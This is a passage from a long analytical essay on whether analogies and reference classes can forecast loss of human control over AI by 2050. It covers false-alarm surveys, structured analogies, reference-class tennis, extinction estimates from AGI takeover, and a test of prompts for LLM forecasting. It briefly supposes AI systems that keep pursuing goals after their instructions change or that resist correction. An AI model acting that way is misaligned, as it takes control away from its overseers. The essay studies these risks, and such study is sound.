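The last two figures are upper limits, since some of the added alarms may have been true. But someone could quote either 5 percent or 53 percent from the same table without changing any facts about the cases.

The surveys share several cases, or close relatives of them, and the next table compares the verdicts.

| Alarm | Why Green and Armstrong call it false | Hansen and Tickner's verdict |
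|---|---|---|
| CFC gases and the ozone layer | Scientists know too little about the relationship | Real risk |
| Passive smoking | Proper studies did not support forecasts of serious harm | Real risk for lung cancer |
| Asbestos | Forecasters extrapolated from workers with long exposure | Real risk in schools |
| Radon gas in homes | Any effect is small or non-existent | Real risk |
| Mad cow disease | Deaths were far below the forecasts, and the link to human illness is unconfirmed | Unsettled |
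| Electrical wiring and cancer | Thousands of studies found no link | Unsettled |

Definitions can't explain all of these differences. There is now broad agreement that CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, according to the publisher's summary of Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Green and Armstrong also say there is no scientific evidence that lead from car exhausts did any harm in practice. Alexander rightly lists leaded petrol among the dangers people should have taken more seriously.

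Governments responded to the warning about CFCs with an international ban, so the number of skin cancers since then doesn't show how many there would have been without the ban. Anyone who concludes that a forecast was wrong because the disaster didn't happen will count every successful warning as a false alarm. Likewise, a warning about AI that persuades developers to take more care may help to prevent what it predicts.

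### The limits of both surveys

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the idea of the climate study but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, he checks the two cases he knows about, radon and electrical wiring. Green and Armstrong had scored each forecast −1 if it got the direction wrong, 0 if there was little or no effect, and +1 if it was accurate. They gave both cases −1. For radon, a −1 would mean that breathing it at home saves lives, which is a minority view. Green and Armstrong later described radon's effect as small or non-existent, which would justify a 0 rather than a −1.

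Gelman also disputes their claim that the government's response to radon was harmful. The government mainly advised people to test their homes and fix any that exceeded a set level, and he guesses that most observers would say this saved lives at a reasonable cost. He also objects that both risks are limited. Radon may cause several thousand cancers a year in the United States, but nobody thought it could cause a catastrophe such as the flooding of Bangladesh. He accepts that we might still learn something from small risks about how people perceive large ones, if the researchers include this extrapolation in their analysis.

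The order of the research is another reason for caution. Armstrong, Green and Soon told the US Congress in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (2011) that they turned to analogies only after concluding that the warming alarm was the product of an "anti-scientific political movement". Armstrong and Green coded all the cases themselves and had by then published short descriptions of only nine. They called the findings preliminary and asked other people to contribute ratings, but a reader shouldn't treat 26 out of 26 as an independent result.

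Hansen and Tickner's survey builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In a response to that article, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that its criteria can label a risk "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, regulators often assume the worst plausible exposure to be safe, and Cox says the article treats such assumptions as true values. That could help explain why it found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that genuine false alarms would remain few.

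Allan Mazur's book suggests a better way to choose cases, which is to use ones that someone else picked before the outcomes were known. In 1977 the researcher Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies about technology. Mazur took 31 of them, dating from 1948 to 1971, and checked a generation later which warnings had been right. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources, 18 were valid and 13 were not. Lawless could not easily have chosen cases by their outcomes, because scientists have since changed their minds about many of them.

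Mazur also found that warnings were more often true if they began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference. But the 18 to 13 count covers only health scares that became public controversies, and whether these are the right past cases to compare with AI is a separate dispute.

### Fears that partly came true

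All three surveys sort alarms into a few categories, but a single fear often contains several predictions. In *The Doomers Were Right*, an essay from October 2025, the blogger algon33 revisits the usual examples of foolish panics and argues that many of the predictions came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people value memorisation less, and coffeehouses did become breeding grounds for revolution. Alexander also makes the point about coffeehouses in a footnote, where he mentions the Glorious and French Revolutions.

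In algon33's view, the pessimists were wrong mainly about how large the damage and the benefits would be. They predicted that coffeehouses would destroy society, but coffeehouses brought some unrest and many benefits. The verdict also depends on whose values we use. People who once recited long poems from memory might think that we lost something important, even if we are glad to have books.

The essay is a useful corrective, but algon33 chose its examples too, and gives no evidence for some of the bolder claims, such as that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. It is also easy for a pessimist to be partly right, since almost any successful invention changes something, and a pessimist who predicts enough changes will usually get one right.

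For AI, it helps to decide in advance which prediction to score. The example of the textile workers is relevant to what will happen to people's jobs, but hardly to the dispute about control, because the looms always remained under their owners' control.

### A procedure for using analogies

Green and Armstrong had earlier developed a method to stop people from settling on the first analogy that supports their view. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, call it "structured analogies". An organiser writes a short, neutral description of the situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Then:

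1. Each expert lists as many similar past situations as they can, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
2. The expert notes the similarities and differences and rates each analogy from 0 to 10.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each analogy to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation.
4. The organiser turns the answers into a forecast with a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

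One expert, for instance, had to forecast how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end. The expert thought of three analogies and rated their similarity to the bid: a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The outcome of the top-rated analogy, the bank takeover, matched a sale at about the original offer price, so that became the forecast.

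Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts wouldn't recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, an occupation of an art gallery by artists who wanted government money, and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. For each one, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes. Random guesses would have been right 28 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts using their own judgment and 46 percent for forecasts made with the method.

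The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy rose most in the dam dispute, from 50 to 92 percent, and fell in the nurses' dispute, from 73 to 57 percent. The best results came from experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, either their own or that of someone close to them. Their forecasts were right 60 percent of the time, though they made only 23.

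In 22 cases in Green and Armstrong's study, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, whereas the fixed rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Green and Armstrong also tested choosing the outcome supported by the most analogies. This was right 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for relying on each expert's closest analogy. The difference is small, but it is a further reason not to compare clusters by counting analogies.

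The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. It covers only eight conflicts, and the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who tried the method but couldn't think of any analogies went into the unaided group, although their forecasts were slightly better than the rest of that group's.

### Adapting the procedure to AI

An organiser could use the same steps for the claim that people will lose control of AI by the end of 2050. They would need to judge past cases by a comparable outcome, such as whether the people who started something could still stop or correct it several decades later. For example, the owner of a power station could switch off the generator, but the settlers who released rabbits in Australia could not recapture them.

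The experts should include people who expect humans to keep control, people who expect them to lose it, and historians with no public position on AI. They would pool their lists and add cases from a collection made for another purpose, as Mazur did. Other people would then use written criteria to decide which cases to keep. The experts would rate how similar each case is to AI by judging whether the reason for its outcome also applies to AI. Ideally, they would read descriptions that stop before the outcome, although this won't work for famous cases such as the atomic bomb.

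The organiser should also separate harm that people averted, harm that was smaller than predicted, and unsettled cases. Publishing a forecast for each way of treating the unsettled cases would show readers how much the result depends on that choice.

This method is unlikely to reach 46 percent accuracy for AI, let alone 60. The experts in the test compared takeovers with other takeovers, and many had lived through something similar. No one has direct experience of losing control to a more capable machine, and nobody will be able to score the forecast for years.

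The climate study also shows that people can follow a procedure and still get a biased answer. Green and Armstrong used a search, written criteria, a coding sheet and a fixed rule. Gelman thought the description looked good until he saw which cases they had listed and how they had scored them. Once they had marked all 26 forecasts as wrong, any reasonable rule would have predicted another false alarm. The rule stops experts from ignoring their own analogies, but it can't correct how people select and score the cases.

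If people from only one side of the AI debate ran the exercise, they could easily repeat this mistake. To guard against that, each side could score the same cases separately and publish both sets of scores. Readers could then see which cases the result depends on and look up the evidence themselves, as Gelman did with radon.

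## Whether the dispute is only reference-class tennis

However carefully people collect past cases, they still have to decide which ones resemble AI. The dynamo and the calculator are relevant if AI is a new technology, while the arrival of humans is relevant if AI is a new kind of intelligent being. Some people who have followed the debate conclude that nothing can settle this choice, and that each side is only answering the other's comparisons with its own. If they are right, there is no point in weighing the reassuring analogies against the alarming ones.

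### Where the idea came from

In October 2005, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a mailing list how to forecast when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that an outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable, and that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI. Hanson had proposed using predictions of events that the forecaster called unprecedented as the reference class. Someone could collect these predictions and count how many came true.

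Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what such a collection would contain, and asked why he shouldn't instead use all predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no ready-made list, so whoever compiled one would have to decide which predictions belonged, and would tend to remember successes or failures depending on their thesis. Yudkowsky thought you have a real outside view when you can open a statistical paper, or ask an expert, and learn what happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing. He declined to say what makes a class obvious, because people would then argue over every criterion. They probably would, but without criteria an opponent has no way to show that a class qualifies.

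In his reply, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition, and had warned that people too readily treat their own problem as unique. He accepted that leaving out cases because of their effect on the result can bias it. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement.

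The argument resumed in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. A contributor called taw classed belief in the singularity (roughly, the idea that self-improving AI will transform the world) with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said that such beliefs had never been right. Commenters soon found other classes. Some pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world. One put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero too.

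Yudkowsky's reply, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, compares three classes for self-improving AI:

- taw's class contains failed prophecies, and suggests that nothing much will happen.
- Hanson's contains the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which started a period of faster growth. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated that the next jump would bring a doubling time of one to two weeks.
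- Yudkowsky's own, if he had to play, would contain the origin of life and the start of human design. It suggests that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

Yudkowsky complained that people can declare any of these classes correct afterwards. If one AI suddenly improves itself, they can say AI was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they can say it was like farming, and if nothing happens, they can say it was like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only weak and vague predictions.

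Hanson answered in the comments that he had offered many arguments besides the growth figures. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. An outside view relies on surface features that are widely known to be useful, while an inside view relies on less visible features and longer chains of inference. He thought the main issue was how well grounded people's abstractions are, so people could compare abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" by how ambiguous they are and how well they have served others who used them.

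Yudkowsky didn't object to this. He also suggested listing the underlying events without their labels, and thought the history of farming would then imply very little about AI. So the two more or less agreed on a method, but they also disagreed about contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was earlier examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't extrapolate the trend in those examples, in which contact became more peaceful as technology advanced, and conclude that aliens would be extremely peaceful.

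### A definition that takes sides

In 2012 Yudkowsky defined reference-class tennis during an argument with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might be a tool like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. The definition has three parts:

- There are many possible classes, and each person has a different favourite.
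- The new case is obviously less like the cited cases than those cases are like one another.
- People cite their class in a way that discourages further argument, for example by saying that it always happens like this.

One forum member complained that, on this definition, only people who are reasoning badly can be playing reference-class tennis. Accusing Karnofsky of it therefore assumes that he is wrong to treat Google Maps as a good guide to AI. Another reply was that refusing to use any reference class can also be a way to win the game, because it implicitly puts AI in the class of things that people predict best by ignoring the past.

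The complaint is fair, and the neutral definition is better. It requires only that nothing settles the choice between the two sides' reference classes, so both sides can be sincere and well informed. It also leaves open whether anything does settle the choice.

### The argument for full reduction

The claim that the whole dispute is tennis can be written out like any other argument:

1. Every analogy relies on a reference class, because it treats the source and the target as two cases of the same kind.
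2. Any case belongs to many classes, which support different forecasts.
3. Nothing neutral selects one class over the others.
4. Therefore people can trade the two clusters, but nobody can weigh them.

Analogies do rely on classes in a weak sense. Anyone who expects AI to spread slowly because electricity did must think that both belong to some wider group, perhaps technologies that pay off only after people reorganise their work. The argument's strength depends on the reason for grouping them, which a critic can check, and not on the size of the group. If a critic shows that AI can do the reorganising itself, the analogy is weaker even if fifty other technologies spread slowly.

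### Every case belongs to many classes

A case belongs to many classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, in a passage quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014). Should we estimate the man's chance of dying from the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis?

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a more awkward case from the philosophical literature. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten have paid. The crowd includes ten scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he sneaked in is 99 percent if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10 percent as a scout, and 33 percent as a Canadian.

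Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects both the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class and its rivals, each of which has its own version of the problem. These rivals include the theory that a probability is a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor may call a patient's risk a degree of belief, but still has to decide which facts about other patients should guide it.

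Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference-class problem arises even in games of chance. People give every number on a roulette wheel the same chance because they consider only the wheel's symmetry. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that used more information and predicted the results better.

The fact that AI belongs to many reference classes doesn't show that the dispute is only reference-class tennis. Every insurance customer also belongs to many classes, yet insurers set prices that keep them in business. If belonging to many classes made a forecast arbitrary, all forecasts would be arbitrary, and no one who calls the AI debate tennis seems to believe that. Their view therefore depends on the claim that there is no neutral way to choose a class.

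### Ways of choosing a class

Reichenbach's own answer was to take "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". For the man with tuberculosis, that might be men of forty who have the disease. The rule gives no answer for Alfred. He is the only Canadian scout at the rodeo, and of the two wider groups he belongs to, neither is narrower than the other in the relevant sense.

The problem matters in trials because each side can offer the reference class that helps its client. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to estimate her original risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The company points out that she smokes. Using every known fact about her would leave a class with one member. Jurors would see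 through a class such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but lawyers will offer only plausible classes, and jurors' intuitions don't help much in choosing between those.

Cheng's solution is to treat each proposed class as a statistical model. A class that is too broad ignores useful information, while one that is too narrow picks up accidents in the data. Statisticians have scores that balance the two, and a common one is Akaike's information criterion:

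score = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of rates the model estimates, *L* is the probability the model gives to what happened, and a lower score is better. Suppose records cover 200 women, 20 of whom got cancer. Treating them as one class gives a score of 132.0. If 15 of the cancers were among 100 smokers and 5 among 100 non-smokers, separating the two groups lowers the score to 128.2, so smoking belongs in the definition of the class. Splitting the women instead by whether they own a blue handbag, with 11 cancers in one group of 100 and 9 in the other, raises the score to 133.8, so the court can ignore handbags.

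Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best reference class, but a court needs only the better of the two that the parties propose. Scoring "technologies" against "more capable species" in this way would require a long list of past cases that both sides could classify, with outcomes comparable to losing control of AI.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, suggests a simpler method: find the features that correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. If there are too few such cases and the wider classes give conflicting estimates, Franklin considers the problem unsolved. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, disagrees and argues that people can often still draw an informative conclusion.

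In Alfred's case, nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid altogether, so at least one payer was both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who was both, so he must have paid. The conflicting percentages hid this answer, which follows from the raw counts, but there are no such counts for AI.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will return. Both have passed every check so far, but for one group of 1,000 patients the first predicts that 30 percent will return and the second predicts 50 percent. The hospital can count how many do. If 320 return, the second model is wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then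 the models rarely disagree by much.

In their example, two fairly accurate models need up to about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 samples before they agree to within five percentage points on 95 percent of cases. That many samples is modest for a hospital system or an insurer. Roth and Tolbert stress that the method doesn't give the right probability for a single patient, and whether people lose control of AI is also a single case.

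| Way of choosing | What it needs | Is it available for losing control of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach's narrowest class | Reliable statistics for a narrow class | No |
| Cheng's scores | Known outcomes for many cases that both sides can classify | No |
| Franklin's relevant features | Similar data, or background knowledge about what matters | Only the background knowledge |
| Thorn's solution | Accurate frequencies for at least the wider classes | Hardly, since people dispute those too |
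| Roth and Tolbert's corrections | Thousands of outcomes | No, though perhaps for smaller questions |

Background knowledge is more useful than the table suggests. Franklin discusses Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate was based on the amounts carried by Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi also collected tolls on a bridge, but nobody needed a statistical test to know that toll collectors were the wrong reference class.

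Background knowledge can also overrule a statistic. Roth and Tolbert recall an evening at a Washington club where most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A white woman handed her coat check to a black member, a historian, and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, and he wasn't wearing one. Race was a worse reference class than dress because a uniform is much better evidence of who works at a club, and anybody present could have seen that.

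There are some neutral grounds for choosing between reference classes. People can reject a class if its defining feature has little to do with the outcome, or if another known feature matters much more, though this rarely narrows the choice to one. Franklin also warns that people's background beliefs have known biases, such as giving too much weight to rare disasters like air crashes, so experts or opponents should be able to question those beliefs.

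### Numbers for an AI catastrophe

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the most thorough attempt to apply reference classes to the danger itself. In it, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of estimates for AI that surpasses humans in all domains and grouped them into a few classes. The table gives his averages for human extinction within fifty years, with more weight on the estimates he found more plausible.

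| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions, of which there are none | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
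| Other extinction threats | Risks such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The average for more capable species is over 1,200 times the average for other extinction threats. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing a row, and each row can be defended. Many people already worry about AI because of what humans did to other animals, and it is equally natural to ask how dangerous other supposed threats to human survival are. The usual objections to each are just as easy to find, since an asteroid isn't trying to do anything, and the causes that wipe out animals, such as hunting and disease, may have no counterpart in AI.

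The estimate also varies within a row, because the same extinction rate can be divided by different numbers of species. About half of all large animal species, including mammoths and giant sloths, died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only more capable species in the class, the estimate is 50 percent. But other great apes are clever too and have caused no known extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides by the eight species of great ape, which gives 6.25 percent. Dividing by some 450 species of primate gives 0.11 percent.

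The estimate from inventions depends on how many there have been. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting assumption that treats extinction and survival alike, as if we had already seen half a case of each. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives:

estimated risk = 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Counting seven inventions that once seemed threatening gives a risk of about 6 percent, and counting 81 gives 0.6 percent, which is close to the range in the table. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that deciding which inventions to count is subjective.

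Combining the classes in different ways, he gets a probability of extinction by 2070 that ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimates that AI might come to control 5 to 60 percent of humanity's present resources. Neither range is the probability that people will lose control by 2050. AI systems could decide humanity's future without killing anybody, and people might still be able to switch off systems that ran 60 percent of the economy.

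Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but "not all that damning". He says some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of estimates suggests what a reasonable range might be. People can also see which class they would have to rely on to get a high or low number. This last point is the most convincing, because two people who disagree about a risk can at least discover that their disagreement is about whether AI is more like a new species or an asteroid.

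But the dispute may still be reference-class tennis. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species and the next most to other extinction threats, because he finds those classes the most informative. Someone else could just as sincerely reverse that order, and they would then be arguing about weights instead of classes. His exercise does challenge extreme views somewhat. Most of his classes don't support a probability of extinction as high as 50%, so anyone who thinks extinction is nearly certain has to rely on some other kind of argument.

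### How easily an opponent can answer

Freitas-Groff has a reference class, recorded in a spreadsheet, but many people who appeal to the outside view have none. That is why Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, asks everyone to stop using the phrase. He recalls people applying it to extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, deference to experts, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. By his guess, only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and the others get their credibility from the success of reference classes elsewhere.

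A reviewer replied that "outside view" marks a real distinction, that people misuse "entropy" too, and that it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this moderate proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Under either proposal, someone who says that AI is safe "on the outside view" should list the cases they are relying on.

Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. In the 2024 discussion of Barnett's essay, he put the two on a single spectrum, according to how hard it is to play reference-class tennis with them. On this view, a class is good to the extent that nobody disputes it, and if your opponent keeps producing other classes, you are both using analogies, whatever you call them. He thought it fair to answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, preferably a brief one,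 but thought people should then discuss how similar each case really is.

The spectrum is useful, although lack of dispute is an imperfect measure. Lawyers will contest a good reference class if it hurts their client, and nobody contests a bad one when everyone shares the same mistake. A better measure may be what an opponent has to know to reply. The exchange is reference-class tennis if naming another example is enough, but it becomes an ordinary argument about causes if the reply has to include a fact about why things happened.

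Analogies to past panics do badly on this measure, because anyone can counter the panic over coffee with tobacco, or the panic over video games with leaded petrol, without knowing anything about AI. Counting the cases doesn't help much, since the result depends heavily on how people treat the doubtful ones.

Electricity is a much better analogy, though only as a guide to speed. The argument is causal: factories benefited from motors only after their owners rebuilt them, and evidence such as Damron's can count against that claim. To answer it, an opponent who names something that spread faster also has to say whether its users had to reorganise anything, and whether an office adopting AI is in the same position.

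The alarming comparisons also vary in how hard they are to answer. Barnett answered the chimpanzee comparison just by naming golden retrievers. The comparison with a more capable species is harder to answer because it includes a causal claim, that humans gained power over other animals through intelligence. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's objection that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. If Carlsmith is right, greater intelligence isn't always enough. Defenders of the comparison then have to explain what else humans had and whether AI will have it too, and neither side can make progress on those questions just by naming more animals.

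### How much of the dispute is tennis

Someone who thinks the dispute is only reference-class tennis would say that arguing about causes raises the same problem. We learn what causes what from past cases, and we have to classify those too. Whether AI is a "tool" or an "agent" is a choice between classes, and most of the analogies in each cluster depend on it. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed to compare abstractions by how well grounded they were, but still disagreed about which ones were well grounded. Even in 2050, whichever side proved right could say that the correct class had been obvious all along.

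This is a strong reply as far as the final forecast goes. With one unfinished case and no agreed class, nobody can derive a precise probability of losing control from history, and Freitas-Groff's thousandfold range is about what we should expect when people try. The reply also refutes any argument that just counts the cases in a cluster, such as four harmless technologies against three dangerous ones.

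The charge of reference-class tennis is weaker against the reasons contained in the analogies, because many of those reasons concern frequent events. Humanity will face the arrival of highly capable AI only once, but thousands of firms are deciding how to use the AI they already have, and developers train and test models all the time. Two people who disagree about how often a trained system keeps pursuing a goal after its instructions change can test many systems and count how often it happens. Their problem is much closer to the hospital's than to Alfred's.

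Höltgen's account of when probabilities are useful supports this division. Forecasts for a set of events are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. If 100 events each have a forecast of 60 percent, about 60 of them should happen. A single forecast about 2050 can't show this, but someone with a consistent method for choosing classes can apply it to a hundred smaller questions about AI and publish the results. A good record would be a reason to prefer that person's classes. Hanson was asking for this kind of evidence when he suggested looking at how well abstractions had served other people.

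Answers to smaller questions may not hold for much more capable systems. A developer might find that a thousand of today's models accept correction and still not know whether a far stronger one would. Anyone who extends the finding to the stronger system has to claim that it belongs in the same class as the weaker ones, and an opponent can counter with the tiger cub analogy. The dispute over reference classes would then be about that one step, and each side could say what it thinks would change as systems become more capable.

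## Weighing the two clusters against each other

Even after both sides write out their analogies as arguments, drop the ones that fail, and agree on how to discount the rest, some of the remaining comparisons will probably suggest that people will keep control of AI and others that they won't. No reference class satisfies everybody, so anyone who wants a single probability has to combine conflicting comparisons.

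### Three ways to combine them

The simplest way to weigh the two clusters is to keep the comparison that most resembles AI and ignore the others. In Green and Armstrong's test on eight real conflicts, this worked slightly better than counting analogies, and it keeps many weak comparisons from outweighing a good one. But people have to agree on which comparison is closest, and most of the disagreement in the AI debate is about that. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will pick electricity, and someone who thinks of it as an agent will pick the rise of humans, so each will end up with roughly the opinion they started with.

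Another way is to average the forecasts that the comparisons imply. Suppose four reassuring comparisons each imply a 10 percent chance of losing control by 2050, and three alarming ones each imply 60 percent. The average of the seven is about 31 percent. Splitting one of the reassuring comparisons, electricity, into electric motors and electric light lowers the average to 29 percent without any new evidence. Averaging within each cluster first avoids this problem and gives 35 percent, but it gives a cluster with one comparison as much weight as a cluster with ten.

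The third way is to multiply likelihood ratios. For the two witnesses to the blue van, starting from even odds, averaging gives 80 percent and multiplying gives 94 percent. Averaging is right if the second witness only repeated the first, and multiplying is right if their errors were unrelated. Most analogies partly overlap, so their ratios need to be discounted before being multiplied. Only this method accounts for how much the comparisons overlap, but it requires numbers that nobody can measure.

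Many forecasters recommend consulting several reference classes because any single choice can be disputed. Manheim (2020) also recommends this in *Multitudinous outside views*, but points out that choosing a class already depends on a theory about what determines the outcome.

Readers wanted to know how to choose between the classes, and one offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem. Another suggested weighting each class by its relevance and simplicity, and perhaps by whether its biases offset those of the others. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing, but that a forecaster really needs a useful model.

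The essay's example is Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 after spending 90 percent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000. That range is a poor guide to the next six months, and including the prices of other car makers would make it a worse one. A model in which prices move at random suggests looking at how much the shares usually move, and the prices of options (contracts to buy or sell shares later at a set price) already reflect the market's estimate of that. Given this model, the forecaster's choice of reference class matters much less. The equivalent for AI would be an agreed account of what keeps a technology under control, which the two sides don't have.

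### A test on language models

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested the advice to use several reference classes, though only on language models. They gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of that year. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations, one of which asked for multiple reference classes.

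The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The models averaged between about 0.21 and 0.23, so their forecasts were not very good.

| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Distinguishable from chance? |
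|---|---|---|
| How often similar events have happened | −0.011 | Only in a simpler, less reliable analysis |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | No |
| Reasoning by analogy | −0.002 | No |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | Yes |

Asking for several classes made almost no difference. The Bayesian prompt, which told the model to start from a prior probability and update it, made forecasts clearly worse. It also made them more extreme, at an average of 20 percentage points from the midpoint, compared with 13 for the plain request. Double counting would have that effect, but the experiment can't show that it was the cause. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models copied the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning.

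These models are very old, and each prompt added only a few sentences. The questions also had answers within weeks, unlike the question of who will control AI in 2050. So the result is weak evidence about what a careful person could do with several classes. But it suggests that naming more classes is not enough, and that a forecaster who multiplies probabilities can be less accurate than one who just guesses.

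### When the evidence conflicts

Triangulation is meant for evidence that agrees. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that evidence from different scientific methods usually conflicts, and a rule about agreement then gives no guidance. In his example, doctors tended to think influenza spread through close contact, because outbreaks rarely jumped long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it unless they were looking after a patient closely. Other researchers thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models of sneezes and a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger had infected many others.

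People who conclude that the analogies for AI are reassuring "on balance" don't explain how they weighed the reassuring ones against the alarming ones. A British guideline had the same flaw when health authorities had to decide between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. It relied on the "balance of evidence" but did not explain how the evidence had been weighed.

Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent evidence, which supports both a claim and its denial, from incongruous evidence, which is about different things and can't be compared without an added assumption. The analogies to electricity and the tiger cub are incongruous. Weighing them against each other requires an assumption, such as that slow adoption gives people enough time to fix any problems with control. If that assumption is implausible, the two shouldn't be weighed against each other. But the normal-technology thesis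 and the comparison with a more capable species are inconsistent, at least on whether people can keep control.

The dispute is then about relevance. Stegenga borrows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's point that the best evidence is often not the most relevant. Economic historians have decades of factory records on electrification, but these have little to do with losing control of AI. The comparison with a more capable species is directly about control, but it relies on one historical case and a loose resemblance. There is no accepted way to weigh the quality of evidence against its relevance.

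Others are less pessimistic. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies that agreement is still a valuable goal for researchers. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, offer a way to diagnose the conflict. They argue that when two groups keep getting opposite results, the usual cause is bias, which averaging more biased studies doesn't remove. Either one group has made a systematic error, or the two were asking different questions without realising it.

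Their main example is Joseph Weber, a physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, with a large aluminium bar. Many other laboratories looked for them and found nothing. Weber also reported a strong match between his recordings and another university's, but critics found that a mix-up over time zones had led him to compare recordings made four hours apart. Correcting this plain mistake did not end the conflict, and neither did collecting more data with similar bars. LIGO finally settled whether the waves could be detected in 2015, using a different kind of detector. The useful work in the meantime was comparing the experiments step by step to find where they diverged, for instance in how each group separated a signal from noise.

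For the AI analogies, this means finding the premise on which the two clusters differ. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give similar advice about predicting when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They note that people with the same training often draw very different conclusions from the same data, and they think decision-makers need to know whether such people disagree about facts, theories or values.

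### Both clusters in one calculation

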